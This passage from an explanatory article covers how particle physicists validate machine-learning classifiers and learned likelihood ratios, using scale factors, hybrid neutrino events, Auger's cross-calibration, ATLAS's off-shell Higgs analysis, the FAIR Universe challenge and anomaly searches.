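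An average scale factor can also hide differences between kinds of probe. Suppose the classifier accepts 3,000 of 5,000 slow muons in data and 3,500 of 5,000 in simulation, but 4,000 of 5,000 fast muons in both. The totals are still 7,000 and 7,500, but the scale factor is 0.857 for slow muons and 1 for fast ones. An analysis that used only fast muons and applied the average of 0.933 would be wrong by almost 7%. Physicists therefore measure scale factors separately for different ranges of momentum, but they can do so only for ranges in which they have probes.

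### Jets from archived LEP data

In *Modern jet flavour tagging in hadronic Z decays with archived ALEPH data*, Defranchis, Fanini and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on collisions that ALEPH, one of the four LEP experiments, recorded in 1994, when LEP was producing Z bosons. A Z boson that decays into quarks produces a quark and the matching antiquark, so if one jet comes from a bottom quark, the other almost always does too.

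The tagger is a Particle Transformer, trained on about a million simulated jets, that gives each jet's probability of being bottom, charm, strange or light (up or down). At the same efficiency for bottom jets, it accepted up to ten times fewer other jets than ALEPH's original taggers. It is also the first strange-jet tagger for LEP data. Strange jets contain more kaons than light jets do, and ALEPH can partly distinguish kaons from pions by how much energy they lose in the detector's gas. This is weak evidence, and when Defranchis and colleagues combined the scores of both jets to select 20% of simulated strange events, 32% of the selected events were of other kinds. The corresponding figure for bottom events was about 0.004%.

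The bottom and charm scores of real and simulated events agreed well, apart from small differences at low scores and among the highest bottom scores. The strange scores disagreed considerably. Defranchis and colleagues attribute this mainly to the simulation getting both the number of neutral particles in a jet and the energy loss in the gas wrong. These quantities matter mostly for recognising strange jets. The team had already removed some of the energy-loss inputs from the strange tagger because these made the disagreement worse.

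To calibrate the tagger, they required one jet in each event to have a high score for a particular flavour and used the other jet as the probe, with no restriction on its score. They compared the numbers of real and simulated probes at each score and turned the ratios into weights. They then weighted each simulated event by the product of its two jets' weights. After this correction, the real and simulated scores agreed over the full range, including the strange-quark scores.

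Some of that agreement is automatic, because the weights came from the same data. The check still has some value, because the weights came from probes opposite a tagged jet but also worked for events in general. The labels are excellent for bottom jets but poor for strange ones. A sample of probes labeled strange contains many light jets, so a disagreement in their scores does not show whether the simulation is wrong about strange jets or light ones.

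Defranchis and colleagues also neglect correlations between the two jets. Both scores depend on the same estimate of where the collision happened, for instance, so an error in that estimate can affect the tag and the probe together. This would matter in a precise measurement of R_b, the fraction of Z decays into quarks that produce bottom quarks. Suppose, for simplicity, that the tagger accepts a fraction ε of bottom jets and no others. The fraction of all jets that pass, f₁, and the fraction of events in which both jets pass, f₂, are

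$$f_1 = R_b\,\varepsilon, \qquad f_2 = R_b\,\varepsilon^2,$$

so ε = f₂/f₁ and R_b = f₁²/f₂. If 6% of jets pass, and both jets pass in 1.8% of events, the efficiency is 30% and R_b is 0.20. Physicists get both numbers from the data, without simulating the efficiency. But if a correlation makes double passes 1% more common than ε² implies, their value of R_b is 1% too low.

ALEPH's physicists extracted efficiencies and R_b together in the 1990s. Defranchis and colleagues describe their calibration as a proof of concept, and leave that joint extraction and a full treatment of systematic uncertainties to later work. Their great advantage is that the probes are the same kind of jet, at the same energy, as the jets in the measurements they hope to improve.

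### NOvA's hybrid neutrino events

The NOvA experiment has no such supply of labelled events. It sends a beam of muon neutrinos from Fermilab, near Chicago, to a 14,000-ton detector 810 km away in Minnesota. Some change into electron neutrinos on the way. The number that change depends on the neutrinos' masses and on whether neutrinos and antineutrinos behave differently. A smaller detector 1 km from the source records the beam before the change.

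Physicists recognise a neutrino by the particles it produces when it strikes a nucleus. A muon neutrino can produce a muon, which leaves a long thin track, and an electron neutrino can produce an electron, which leaves a wider shower. In both cases the struck nucleus also gives off hadrons. For some neutrinos, only the hadrons are visible, and these may include a neutral pion, whose decay into photons can look like an electron.

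In *A Convolutional Neural Network Neutrino Event Classifier* (2016), Aurisano, Radovic and colleagues trained a network designed for images to tell these events apart. Its input is two pictures of each event, from above and from the side, each 100 detector planes deep and 80 cells wide. They trained it on 80% of a set of 4.7 million simulated events. In simulation, the network accepted 49% of electron-neutrino events, compared with 35% for an earlier method of similar purity.

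*Data-Driven Validation of NOvA's Convolutional Neural Network for Electron (Anti)Neutrino Selection* (Hall, 2023) explains why physicists can't repeat this measurement on real electron neutrinos. The beam contains a few from the start, but their energies differ from those of the signal, and picking them out would require the classifier under test. The electron neutrinos in the far detector are the signal itself, which the analysis keeps blinded. Counting the accepted events in the near detector can't isolate the classifier's efficiency either. *Constraints on Oscillation Parameters from νe Appearance and νμ Disappearance in NOvA* (2017) reports about 10% more of them in data than in simulation, but an error in the simulated beam or interaction rate could cause such an excess even if the classifier's efficiency were correct.

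NOvA's physicists therefore build events that are partly real and partly simulated. Gandrajula and Groh (2018), in *Systematic Uncertainties and Cross-Checks for the NOvA Joint νμ+νe Analysis*, describe the steps:

1. Select muon-neutrino interactions in the near detector, where they are plentiful, and delete the muon's track. Close to the point of interaction, hadrons may have left energy in the same cells. As *A Data-Driven Method of Background Prediction at NOvA* (2013) explains, physicists subtract only the energy that a muon typically deposits there and keep the rest.
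2. Simulate an electron with the same starting point, direction and energy as the deleted muon.
3. Add the electron's hits to what remains of the event, and run the reconstruction and the classifier from the beginning.

They do the same with simulated muon-neutrino interactions and compare the two efficiencies. In 2018 these agreed to about 2%. *An Improved Measurement of Neutrino Oscillation Parameters by the NOvA Experiment* (2021) blames earlier differences in efficiency on mistakes in grouping the detector's hits, a step that comes before the classifier, and puts the remaining differences below 1%. Hall gives the numbers for NOvA's 2020 analysis:

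| Beam | Accepted with real hadrons | Accepted with simulated hadrons | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrinos | 564,669 of 709,112 (79.6%) | 619,908 of 772,566 (80.2%) | −0.76% |
| Antineutrinos | 348,151 of 418,245 (83.2%) | 397,454 of 475,300 (83.6%) | −0.46% |

With so many events, these differences are too large to be due to chance, but they hardly affect the result. NOvA expected about 59 signal events in the neutrino beam, and 0.76% of 59 is less than half an event. The total count of 82, which includes background, has a statistical uncertainty of about 9.

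### Which half of the event the hybrids test

The hybrids test how the classifier responds to real hadrons, but not to real electrons, because the electron is simulated in both samples. If the simulated electron showers were too narrow and the classifier recognised them too easily, both efficiencies would be too high by about the same amount, and the comparison would show no difference.

NOvA tests the showers separately with muons from cosmic rays, which cross the far detector about 140,000 times a second. Some of these muons radiate a photon, which starts a shower. Physicists remove the muon from the data and give the shower to the classifier. Gandrajula and Groh found that the efficiencies for real and simulated showers agreed within 6% for the neutrino beam and 3% for the antineutrino beam. Hall describes a second sample, in which muons decayed in flight into electrons that started showers.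 The efficiencies for this sample agreed within the errors, but the simulated sample was small. Cosmic muons come mostly from above, while the beam is nearly horizontal, so physicists had to reweight both samples to match the angles of the signal.

An accelerator can supply electrons with more certain labels. MINOS, an earlier experiment in the same beamline, measured its classifier's efficiency on single electrons from a test beam. *Initial Results for Electron-Neutrino Appearance in MINOS* (2009) reports that the result agreed with simulation to within 2.6%. MINOS also made hybrid events, found an efficiency difference of −0.3%, and applied it as a correction.

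None of these samples contains a real electron together with the real hadrons from the same interaction. NOvA's separate checks on the showers and the hadrons are reassuring, but those on the showers are several times less precise.

The hybrids also differ from the signal in the far detector. A muon travels farther than an electron shower of the same energy, and physicists keep a hybrid only if the original muon stopped inside the small near detector. The sample is therefore short of energetic and wide-angle electrons. Hall found that the range of energies and angles the hybrids cover well contains about 92% of the simulated far-detector signal for the neutrino beam and 88% for the antineutrino beam.

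Within that range, Hall calculated the ratio of the efficiencies in data and simulation for events with different shares of hadronic energy. In the 2020 antineutrino sample, the ratio was 0.994 for events with almost no hadronic energy but 0.91 ± 0.02 where hadrons carried 40–45% of the energy. The average difference is less than half a percent, but an analysis that concentrated on the less common events, where the difference is about 9%, could not rely on that average.

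### Auger's cross-calibration

Physicists at the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina can check a network against a second instrument that records the same events. The observatory studies extremely high-energy cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei from space. Each nucleus starts a shower of particles in the atmosphere, and the depth at which the shower is largest gives a clue to the mass of the nucleus. Physicists express this depth as the amount of air the shower has crossed, in grams per square centimetre. On average, iron showers reach their maximum after crossing roughly 100 g/cm² less air than proton showers of the same energy.

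Auger's 27 telescopes can record a shower's development from the faint light it produces, but only on dark, moonless nights, about 15% of the time. Its 1,660 water tanks, spread over 3,000 km², work almost continuously but detect only the particles that reach the ground. In *Measurement of the Depth of Maximum of Air-Shower Profiles*, Abdul Halim, Abreu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to estimate the depth of maximum from the tanks' signals. The network is a regression model, not a classifier, so the test measures the size of its errors instead of an efficiency.

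The network learned from 400,000 simulated showers started by protons and by helium, oxygen and iron nuclei. The simulation used EPOS-LHC, a model of hadron collisions. When Abdul Halim and colleagues tested the network on showers from two other models, the depths it estimated were too small on average, by about 5 g/cm² for one model and 12 g/cm² for the other.

They then compared the network with the telescopes on 1,642 real showers for which both had good data. The correlation between the two sets of depths was 0.70, close to the 0.73 they expected from simulation. But the network's depths were too small by 31.4 ± 0.8 g/cm² on average. Without a correction, the cosmic rays would have seemed much heavier than they are. The tests with other models had suggested an error of at most about 15 g/cm² for a realistic mixture of nuclei, less than half the error found in the real showers.

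A likely cause of the offset is that all the standard models produce too few muons. In a trial with a modified model that makes 40% more muons in proton showers, the network's error was about −40 g/cm², so a muon shortage could explain an offset of this size. However, the modification is artificial, and Abdul Halim and colleagues do not rule out faults in the simulated detector.

They corrected the offset by adding 31.7 g/cm² to every estimate, a value from a fit that showed no significant change in the offset with energy. This correction forced the network's average depth to match the telescopes' average. But adding a constant cannot change how the depth varies with energy or how widely it scatters among showers of similar energy, so both remain independent tests. The network's average depth increased by 24.1 ± 1.2 g/cm² for each tenfold increase in energy, compared with 26 ± 2 g/cm² for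 the telescopes. The scatter also agreed well.

Abdul Halim and colleagues had made other corrections, such as for the ageing of the tanks, using the tanks alone. Together with stricter selection, these raised the correlation with the telescopes' measurements from 0.62 to 0.70. This is good evidence that the corrections removed real errors, because they were derived without the telescopes.

The telescope depths are themselves measurements, with a systematic uncertainty of roughly 10 g/cm². *Depth of Maximum of Air-Shower Profiles above 10^17.7 eV* (2026) describes how Auger calibrates the telescopes with a light source of known intensity and checks them every night with light-emitting diodes. An error in the telescopes' depth scale would pass into the network's results, so comparing the network with the telescopes could not reveal it.

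The labelled showers are scarcest at the highest energies, where the network is most useful. The network's full sample contains 48,824 showers and extends to 100 EeV (10²⁰ electronvolts), while the telescope measurements end at about 50 EeV. Abdul Halim and colleagues do not expect the correction to change much at high energy, because simulations show very little bias above 30 EeV. The simulations are weak support for this, since the same kind of simulation did not correctly predict the size of the main offset.

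They therefore tried several corrections that vary with energy. One of their main findings, that the depth does not increase with energy at a constant rate, held at 4.4 standard deviations or more under every correction. But the significance of a more detailed claim, that the rate changes at three energies instead of two, fell from 3.3 standard deviations to about 2 under the most flexible corrections. There were too few high-energy showers to constrain those corrections.

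### Particles with no labelled sample

None of these methods can supply real examples of a particle that nobody has observed. Physicists can test only the parts of its expected decay that also occur in known processes. If the new particle decays into top quarks, ordinary top quarks can provide the scale factors, as they did for ATLAS's top tagger, although top quarks become rare at the highest momenta. If no known decay has the same products, physicists may have to use a similar one, as LHCb did with its control channel.

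In both cases the correction may not carry over exactly to the new events, and it is hard to know how much error to allow for. In the invented muon example, a physicist who had only slow probes would measure a scale factor of 0.857 and be wrong by 14% on fast muons. Hall's results show a variation almost as large among real hybrid events.

If the search finds nothing, an error of this size makes its upper limit wrong by a similar amount, as with LHCb's limit on the tau decay. The error could be larger if the particle exists but looks quite different from the simulated signal, because the classifier might then reject nearly all of its decays. Even perfect scale factors from known particles would not reveal this.

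## ATLAS's off-shell Higgs measurement: testing a learned likelihood ratio

Physicists can correct an inefficient tagger with a scale factor because they only count the events that pass its threshold. Some newer analyses instead convert each event's score into a likelihood ratio and use it directly in a fit, as Gambhir and colleagues did to estimate quark fractions.

This removes the protection Nachman described, under which a badly trained network usually reduces precision without causing bias. If a network assigns an event a ratio of 4 where the correct ratio is 3, the fit uses 4 and the result can be wrong. The ATLAS Collaboration (2024) set out a method for training such networks and checking their ratios in *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS*, and applied it to real data in a companion paper on the Higgs boson.

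### The width of the Higgs boson

The Higgs boson has a mass of 125 GeV, with a small natural spread called its width. The Standard Model predicts a width of 4.1 MeV, and a different value could be a sign of unknown particles. Detectors measure the mass to within 1.5 to 3 GeV, hundreds of times too coarse to measure the width directly.

Physicists can infer the Higgs boson's width from rare "off-shell" Higgs bosons, which have a mass far above 125 GeV. The rate of ordinary Higgs bosons is proportional to the strength of the particle's interactions divided by its width, while the off-shell rate depends only on the interactions. If the interaction strength and the width both doubled, the ordinary rate would stay the same and the off-shell rate would double. Comparing the two rates therefore gives the width, provided no new physics changes the interactions differently at high mass.

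The ATLAS Collaboration (2024), in *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the H∗→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel*, looked for off-shell Higgs bosons that decay into two Z bosons and then into four electrons or muons. It measured the signal strength μ, the off-shell rate divided by the Standard Model prediction. The difficulty is that two gluons can produce the same four particles without a Higgs boson, and quantum mechanics makes the two processes interfere. The expected number of events is

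$$N(\mu) = \mu S + \sqrt{\mu}\,I + B,$$

where S is the signal, B is the background and I is the interference, which is negative overall.

If S = 10, I = −20 and B = 100 (invented numbers), the expected count is 90 for μ = 1 but 100 for both μ = 0 and μ = 4. A count alone therefore cannot distinguish no off-shell Higgs bosons from four times the predicted rate. The two cases differ in the masses and angles of the events, but which differences matter most depends on μ, so no single score is best for every value of μ. ATLAS therefore wanted the full likelihood ratio.

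### From a score to a probability ratio

Let p₀(x) and p₁(x) be the probabilities of an event x under two hypotheses, and suppose physicists train a classifier on equal numbers of events from each. Among training events close to x, a fraction p₁/(p₀ + p₁) come from the second hypothesis. The usual training procedure minimises the cross-entropy, which for these events is proportional to

$$-p_1\log s - p_0\log(1-s),$$

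where s is the score. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so p₁/s = p₀/(1 − s), and therefore

$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0+p_1}, \qquad r = \frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

An event with a score of 0.8 is thus 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first. A real network only approximates this ratio, because its training data and flexibility are limited.

A small error in the score can cause a large error in the ratio. A score of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99, while a score of 0.98 gives 49. Errors in the ratios also accumulate, because physicists multiply the ratios of all the events in a sample. If each of 100 ratios is 5% too high, the product is too high by a factor of about 130.

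The AUC does not detect such errors. Squaring every score would keep the events in the same order and so leave the AUC unchanged, but the score of 0.8 would become 0.64, and that event's ratio would fall from 4 to 1.8.

### Checks on a learned ratio

The definition of r leads to several checks. The average of r over events from p₀ must be 1, because multiplying p₀ by p₁/p₀ gives p₁, which sums to 1 over all possible events. For the same reason, a sample of events from p₀, each weighted by its r, must have the same distribution as p₁ in every variable. ATLAS calls this check reweighting closure.

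The second check is much stricter than the first, as an invented example with three kinds of event shows:

| Kind of event | Share in p₀ | Share in p₁ | Correct r | Faulty r | Share in p₀ after weighting by the faulty r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The faulty ratio also averages to 1, since 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 1, but the weighted shares do not match p₁.

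Physicists also check that the scores are calibrated, so that about 80% of events with scores near 0.8 come from p₁. This check is not sufficient either, because a useless classifier that gives every event a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, and its ratios average to 1. It fails only the reweighting test, because weighting the p₀ sample by its ratios leaves the sample unchanged.

Real events have many variables, and a weighted sample can match p₁ in each one separately while having the wrong correlations. Physicists can check for this by training a second classifier to separate the weighted sample from genuine p₁ events. If r is right, the second classifier's AUC should be 0.5. An AUC of 0.5 could also mean that this classifier is too weak to find a difference, so ATLAS suggests that it can be larger than the networks under test.

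As a last check, physicists test the final result by generating many artificial datasets, called pseudo-experiments, with a known μ and calculating a 68% confidence interval from each. The intervals have correct coverage if 68% of them contain the true μ.

Intervals can have correct coverage even if r is wrong, because physicists can use pseudo-experiments to set them. In this procedure, the Neyman construction, they simulate thousands of experiments at each possible μ and find how large a disagreement with that μ arises by chance. The interval contains every μ for which the real disagreement falls within the smallest 68% of the simulated ones. A faulty r makes the intervals wider than necessary, but they still have the right coverage as long as the pseudo-experiments are realistic.

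### ATLAS's networks and nuisance parameters

ATLAS described each event with 14 quantities, including the mass of the four leptons, the angles between them and the number of jets. One network separated a signal region from a control region dominated by ordinary production of Z pairs from quarks. In the signal region, other networks compared each of eight simulated samples with the same reference sample. ATLAS built the reference from two signal-rich samples because the likelihood ratio would be unreliable wherever the reference had almost no events.

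The theory specifies how much each sample contributes at a given μ, so ATLAS could combine the learned ratios with a formula:

$$\frac{p(x|\mu)}{p_{\rm ref}(x)} = \frac{1}{\nu(\mu)}\sum_J f_J(\mu)\,\nu_J\,\frac{p_J(x)}{p_{\rm ref}(x)}.$$

Here ν_J is the expected number of events in sample J, f_J(μ) is its multiplier and ν(μ) is the total. No network had to learn how the distributions depend on μ, and ATLAS could check the networks one sample at a time.

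Each network had five layers of 1,000 neurons. Because a network's estimates depend on its random starting point and training events, ATLAS trained 100 to 700 networks for each ratio and averaged their estimates. It also divided the simulated events into ten parts so that no network evaluated an event it had trained on. Training the networks for a simplified demonstration took about 4,000 hours on graphics processors.

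The measurement has 127 nuisance parameters, adjustable numbers that represent systematic uncertainties such as the calibration of jet energies. For a typical parameter, ATLAS simulated events with its value shifted up and down by one standard deviation, and trained more networks to estimate how each shift changes an event's probability. If one shift makes an event 10% more probable and another makes it 5% less probable, ATLAS multiplies 1.10 by 0.95 to get a combined effect of 1.045. Multiplying them assumes that the effects are independent, as conventional LHC analyses also do.

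The fit adjusts μ and all the nuisance parameters together, with a penalty for moving a nuisance parameter away from its separately measured value. ATLAS warns that a fit can determine a nuisance parameter too precisely by exploiting poorly known details of an uncertainty. ATLAS found no significant difference between the fitted values and the separate measurements.

### The checks ATLAS made

ATLAS tested its ratios on simulated samples with μ = 0.3, where interference dominates, and μ = 1.7, where the signal dominates. The calibration was good at both values. It also reweighted a Standard Model sample to each value and compared the resulting distributions with the correct ones. It repeated such comparisons for a very large number of quantities, including some that the networks had not received as inputs. A second network could not distinguish reweighted events from genuine ones, although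 ATLAS notes that this test covers only a limited range of possible events.

ATLAS used several of these checks to choose the size and training of the networks, so the networks passed partly because they were selected to. This matters less than it did in the LHCb contest, because the tests apply directly to the ratio the fit uses. The remaining risk is an error in a region the tests cover poorly.

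The whole method also passed a closure test, in which the fit returned the correct μ for simulated datasets over a wide range of true values. The fit still returned the correct μ when ATLAS replaced the Sherpa simulation of the main background with one from Powheg, which matches the hard collision to the parton shower differently. This result is more reassuring than the quark-fraction estimate on Herwig jets, probably because the inputs are mostly lepton momenta and angles instead of the detailed contents of jets. ATLAS did not report replacing the signal simulation in the same way.

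These tests only partly address a weakness in the intervals. Simulations with higher-order corrections produce some events with negative weights, which physicists cannot draw at random. ATLAS therefore made its pseudo-experiments by drawing events from the reference sample according to the learned ratios. An error in the ratios would affect both the fit and the pseudo-experiments, so coverage would look correct there even if it were wrong for events from the original simulation.

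### The gain over the earlier analysis

ATLAS had already analysed the same collisions with histograms, using the same event selection, so the two results are easy to compare. The table gives 68% intervals in brackets. "Both channels" adds an older histogram analysis of decays into two leptons and two neutrinos.

| | Histograms | Learned ratios |
|---|---|---|
| μ, four leptons | 0.79 (0.02 to 2.00) | 0.87 (0.33 to 1.62) |
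| Expected interval for μ, four leptons | below 2.14 | 0.05 to 2.04 |
| Significance, four leptons | 0.8σ | 2.5σ |
| Expected significance, four leptons | 0.5σ | 1.3σ |
| μ, both channels | 1.09 (0.54 to 1.81) | 1.06 (0.61 to 1.67) |
| Higgs width, both channels | 4.37 MeV (2.13 to 7.43) | 4.29 MeV (2.41 to 6.95) |

The significance measures the evidence against there being no off-shell Higgs bosons. Its increase from 0.8σ to 2.5σ overstates the benefit of the method, because the data happened to be favourable. If the Standard Model is correct, only about 11% of experiments would produce evidence at least this strong. The expected significance is a fairer measure, and it still rose substantially, from 0.5σ to 1.3σ. If significance grew with the square root of the amount of data, the histogram analysis would have needed roughly seven times as many collisions to reach an expected 1.3σ. The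 width measurement improved less, with an interval about 14% shorter.

ATLAS used a simplified demonstration to show where such gains come from. A histogram of one fixed score with 15 bins did worst. Choosing a different score for each μ helped, and using up to 90 bins brought the result close to the learned ratios' result. But fine bins need many simulated events, and the calculation can become unstable.

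The method takes a lot of computing power. *Finite Asimov Sample Construction in Unbinned Neural Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) reports that a single fit to a sample of millions of simulated events takes ATLAS 10 to 20 processor hours and 100 to 500 gigabytes of memory. Others have extended the approach in simulated studies. Bahl, Plehn and Schmal (2025), in *Unbinning global LHC analyses*, combined four processes that produce pairs of bosons and found that learned ratios again did better than histograms. *Sequential SBI for Resonance Searches at the LHC* (2026) uses the observed data to choose which parameter values to simulate next when the number of simulations is limited.

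### The FAIR Universe challenge

*FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition that directly tested the width and coverage of confidence intervals. Contestants had to measure μ for ordinary Higgs bosons decaying into two tau leptons. They received 280 million simulated events and a program that could distort them in six ways, three that changed the measured energies or momenta and three that changed the amount of background. Their programs then had to give a 68.27% confidence interval for μ in datasets where both μ and the distortions were unknown.

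A typical dataset represents about 1,015 Higgs events and 1.05 million background events. One distortion typically changes the background by 0.1%, which adds or removes about as many events as the whole signal. Contestants therefore could not rely on a simple count and had to use the shapes of the distributions to estimate the distortions along with μ.

The score depended on the average width w of the intervals and on their coverage c:

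$$\text{score} = -\ln\left[(w+0.01)\,f(c)\right].$$

The penalty f is 1 if the coverage is within two standard errors of 68.27%. With 1,000 pseudo-experiments, that range is about 65.3% to 71.2%. Outside the range, f rises with the fourth power of the distance from it if coverage is too low, and with the third power if coverage is too high. Low coverage is penalized more steeply because physicists consider it worse to understate an uncertainty than to overstate it. An entry with 60% coverage would have a penalty of about 170, as if its intervals were 170 times as wide.

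*Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers reran the three best entries on 100,000 new pseudo-experiments. The top two, from a team at the Institute of High Energy Physics in Vienna and from Ibrahim Elsharkawy at the University of Illinois, were too close to rank and shared first place. Yota Hashizume of Kyoto University came third with decision trees that took only an hour to train.

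The Vienna team used learned ratios much as ATLAS did, training one classifier for the four kinds of event and further networks for the effects of the distortions. They also calibrated the classifier's output in a separate step, which ATLAS had avoided because it can spoil the other checks. Their intervals were 20% narrower than those from a conventional histogram of the same classifier's scores. Elsharkawy instead trained networks to model signal and background in a way that was less sensitive to the distortions. He passed their output to a classifier, made histograms of its scores and used a Neyman construction to get the intervals.

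According to *Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties* (2025), the top two entries had average coverages of 66.8% and 67.0%, both slightly too low, and average interval widths of 0.46 and 0.50. Benato and colleagues found that the two methods' results were only weakly correlated, so combining the methods should work better than using either alone.

The organisers found only one trick specific to the competition. Contestants knew that μ never exceeded 3, so they could narrow their intervals by cutting them off there, without excluding the true value. This is much less serious than the tricks in the LHCb contest, because the organisers scored the intervals directly against the true μ.

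But the contestants had the program that produced the distortions, and Benato and colleagues acknowledge that the competition covered "known unknowns" and not unexpected errors. Doing well shows that a method can handle six distortions of a known form, but physicists need more than that with real data.

### Classifiers that test simulators

The second-classifier check can also test a simulator. Physicists increasingly train generative networks on the output of conventional simulators to produce more events quickly. Das, Favaro and colleagues (2024), in *How to understand limitations of generative networks*, trained classifiers to separate the generated events from the originals and converted the scores into ratios. The generator produces events with a ratio far above 1 too rarely, and those with a ratio far below 1 too often.

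They argue that physicists should look at the whole distribution of ratios instead of the AUC. In one example, they imitated a faulty generator by removing only the jets above a certain mass from a sample. The classifier's AUC was 0.495, which looks like random guessing. Yet the ratios had a long tail above 1 that contained only original jets, and selecting jets with ratios above 1.05 picked out the missing high masses.

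If the generator never produces 1% of the original events and is otherwise perfect, an ideal classifier can recognise that 1% but must guess for the rest. Its AUC is then 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. ATLAS's second network found no difference, but for the same reason this does not exclude errors in rare events. ATLAS's comparisons of many individual distributions are a better safeguard, which matters because rare events with extreme ratios can strongly influence the fit.

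An AUC also doesn't show whether a small difference could be due to chance. *Learning to Validate Generative Models* (Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the New Physics Learning Machine, a method first developed to search collision data for new phenomena. The method trains a classifier to separate a test sample from a larger reference sample, then combines the learned ratios into one number that measures the disagreement. Physicists repeat the procedure with test samples drawn from the reference to see how large the number gets by chance.

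Cappelli and colleagues tried this on generators that had learned artificial distributions in 4 to 30 dimensions. In four dimensions, a generator trained on 100,000 events disagreed with the truth by a median of 9.9 standard deviations, and one trained on 500,000 events by 1.9. The second generator might seem acceptable, but the result depended on the size of the test sample:

| Events in the test sample | Median disagreement |
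|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.4σ |
| 10,000 | 1.9σ |
| 20,000 | 3.7σ |
| 40,000 | 5.9σ |

The generator was the same in every row, so a pass means only that the test could not detect an error with that many events. Physicists who plan to use 40,000 generated events should not rely on a test with 5,000.

### When the simulation is wrong about nature

All these checks compare a learned ratio or a generator with simulated or artificial events, so they cannot reveal an error that every simulation shares. The comparison of Pythia with Herwig has the same limitation.

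The earlier example with three kinds of event shows how wrong the result can be when the simulation is inaccurate. Let p₀ be the simulated background and p₁ the simulated signal, and suppose the learned r is exactly right for both. The simulated background contains 50% of kind A, 30% of B and 20% of C, but real background contains 45%, 30% and 25%. Physicists collect 6,000 real events, all background, and fit them with a mixture of p₀ and p₁. A mixture with one sixth signal matches the observed shares exactly, so they conclude that the sample contains about 1,000 signal events, with a statistical error of about 100.

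The fit is perfect, so a goodness-of-fit test would detect no problem. In simulation, 68% of the intervals would contain the true value, but in reality almost none would. A nuisance parameter that moved background from kind A to kind C would correct this by widening the interval, but only if physicists had thought to include it.

The ATLAS Collaboration acknowledges that its method inherits this problem from conventional analyses, and it uses real data to reduce it. The fit to the real events corrected the simulated main background, increasing it by 12% for events without jets and reducing it by about 14% for events with two or more. But within each group, the distribution of the other quantities still comes from simulation, apart from the changes that the nuisance parameters allow. *Many Wrongs Make a Right* (2026) pursues the more ambitious goal of getting unbiased measurements from biased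 simulations.

For now, ATLAS's result is less vulnerable than the example because it is based on few events. In the four-lepton measurement, the statistical uncertainty on μ is +0.73 and −0.50, while the combined systematic uncertainties contribute +0.17 and −0.14. If the true systematic uncertainty were twice as large, the total upper uncertainty would rise only from 0.75 to about 0.80. With a hundred times as much data, the statistical part would shrink to about 0.07, and correcting the same underestimate would nearly double the total.

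## Anomaly searches tested by finding known particles

The networks in ATLAS's Higgs measurement were trained on simulated examples of every process they had to recognise. Physicists searching for a particle that no theory has predicted have no such examples to train on or to measure a classifier's efficiency with. In an anomaly search, they train the classifier to pick out events that differ from the known background in any way, and they can test the search by checking whether it finds a known particle.

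### Classification without labels

Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, showed that a classifier can learn to separate signal from background without knowing which events are which. Their aim was to avoid training on imperfect simulations. The method needs two samples that contain different proportions of signal. Suppose a fraction f₁ of one sample and a smaller fraction f₂ of the other is signal, and let r be an event's likelihood ratio of signal to background. An ideal classifier trained to tell the two samples apart ranks events by

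$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=\frac{f_1 r+(1-f_1)}{f_2 r+(1-f_2)},$$

which increases with r whenever f₁ is larger than f₂. It therefore ranks events in the same order as a classifier trained on correct labels. This holds only if the background looks the same in both samples, and the signal does too.

A new particle would supply two such samples, because its decays would cluster around one mass. Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues (2021), in *The LHC Olympics 2020*, describe a search for a heavy particle that decays into two jets:

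1. Calculate the mass of each pair of jets, and divide the mass range into 16 intervals. Take three neighbouring intervals as the window and the two on either side of them as sidebands.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish events in the window from events in the sidebands, using properties of the individual jets.
3. Keep only the events with the highest scores, for example the top 1%.
4. Fit a smooth curve to the masses of the surviving events outside the window, and look for an excess above the curve inside it.
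5. Move the window and repeat.

The classifier never scores an event it was trained on, because it could otherwise memorise the events in the window and create an excess. The jet properties must also be nearly independent of the pair's mass, or the classifier can produce a false peak, as in the LHCb contest.

The classifier's performance depends on how much signal the data contain. If 1% of the window is signal and the sidebands have none, the ratio above is 0.99 + 0.01r. An event 50 times more probable as signal than as background (r = 50) gets only 1.49, which is hard to learn from a limited sample. With no signal, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the classifier learns only noise. In one simulated comparison, the method reached AUCs above 0.90 with plenty of signal. Below about three signal events per 1,000 background events, it did worse than an autoencoder, a network that is trained to compress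 and reconstruct events and treats those it reconstructs badly as anomalous.

### Three kinds of test

*Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) points out that physicists cannot fix such a classifier before they look at the signal region, because it trains on the events there. They therefore have to test the whole procedure, from training to the final fit.

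In a rediscovery test, physicists run the search on real data that contain a known particle and check whether it finds a significant excess. In a signal injection test, which is a type of closure test, they add simulated signal events to the background. They repeat this with different amounts of signal because the classifier changes each time. In a background-only test, they run the search on events without a signal and count the false peaks. A correctly calibrated search should report an excess above 2σ in about 2.3% of these runs.

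Each test has a practical difficulty. There may be no known particle that resembles the one sought. Injected events come from a simulator and reflect any errors in it. Nobody can guarantee that a sample of real events contains no unknown particle.

A search that finds a signal may still be no better than a plain search for a peak. Selecting events multiplies the significance by roughly ε_S/√ε_B, where ε_S and ε_B are the fractions of signal and background that pass. Keeping 30% of the signal and 1% of the background triples it. Amram and colleagues note that a classifier with an AUC of about 0.7 sometimes gives no improvement.

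### The upsilon in CMS open data

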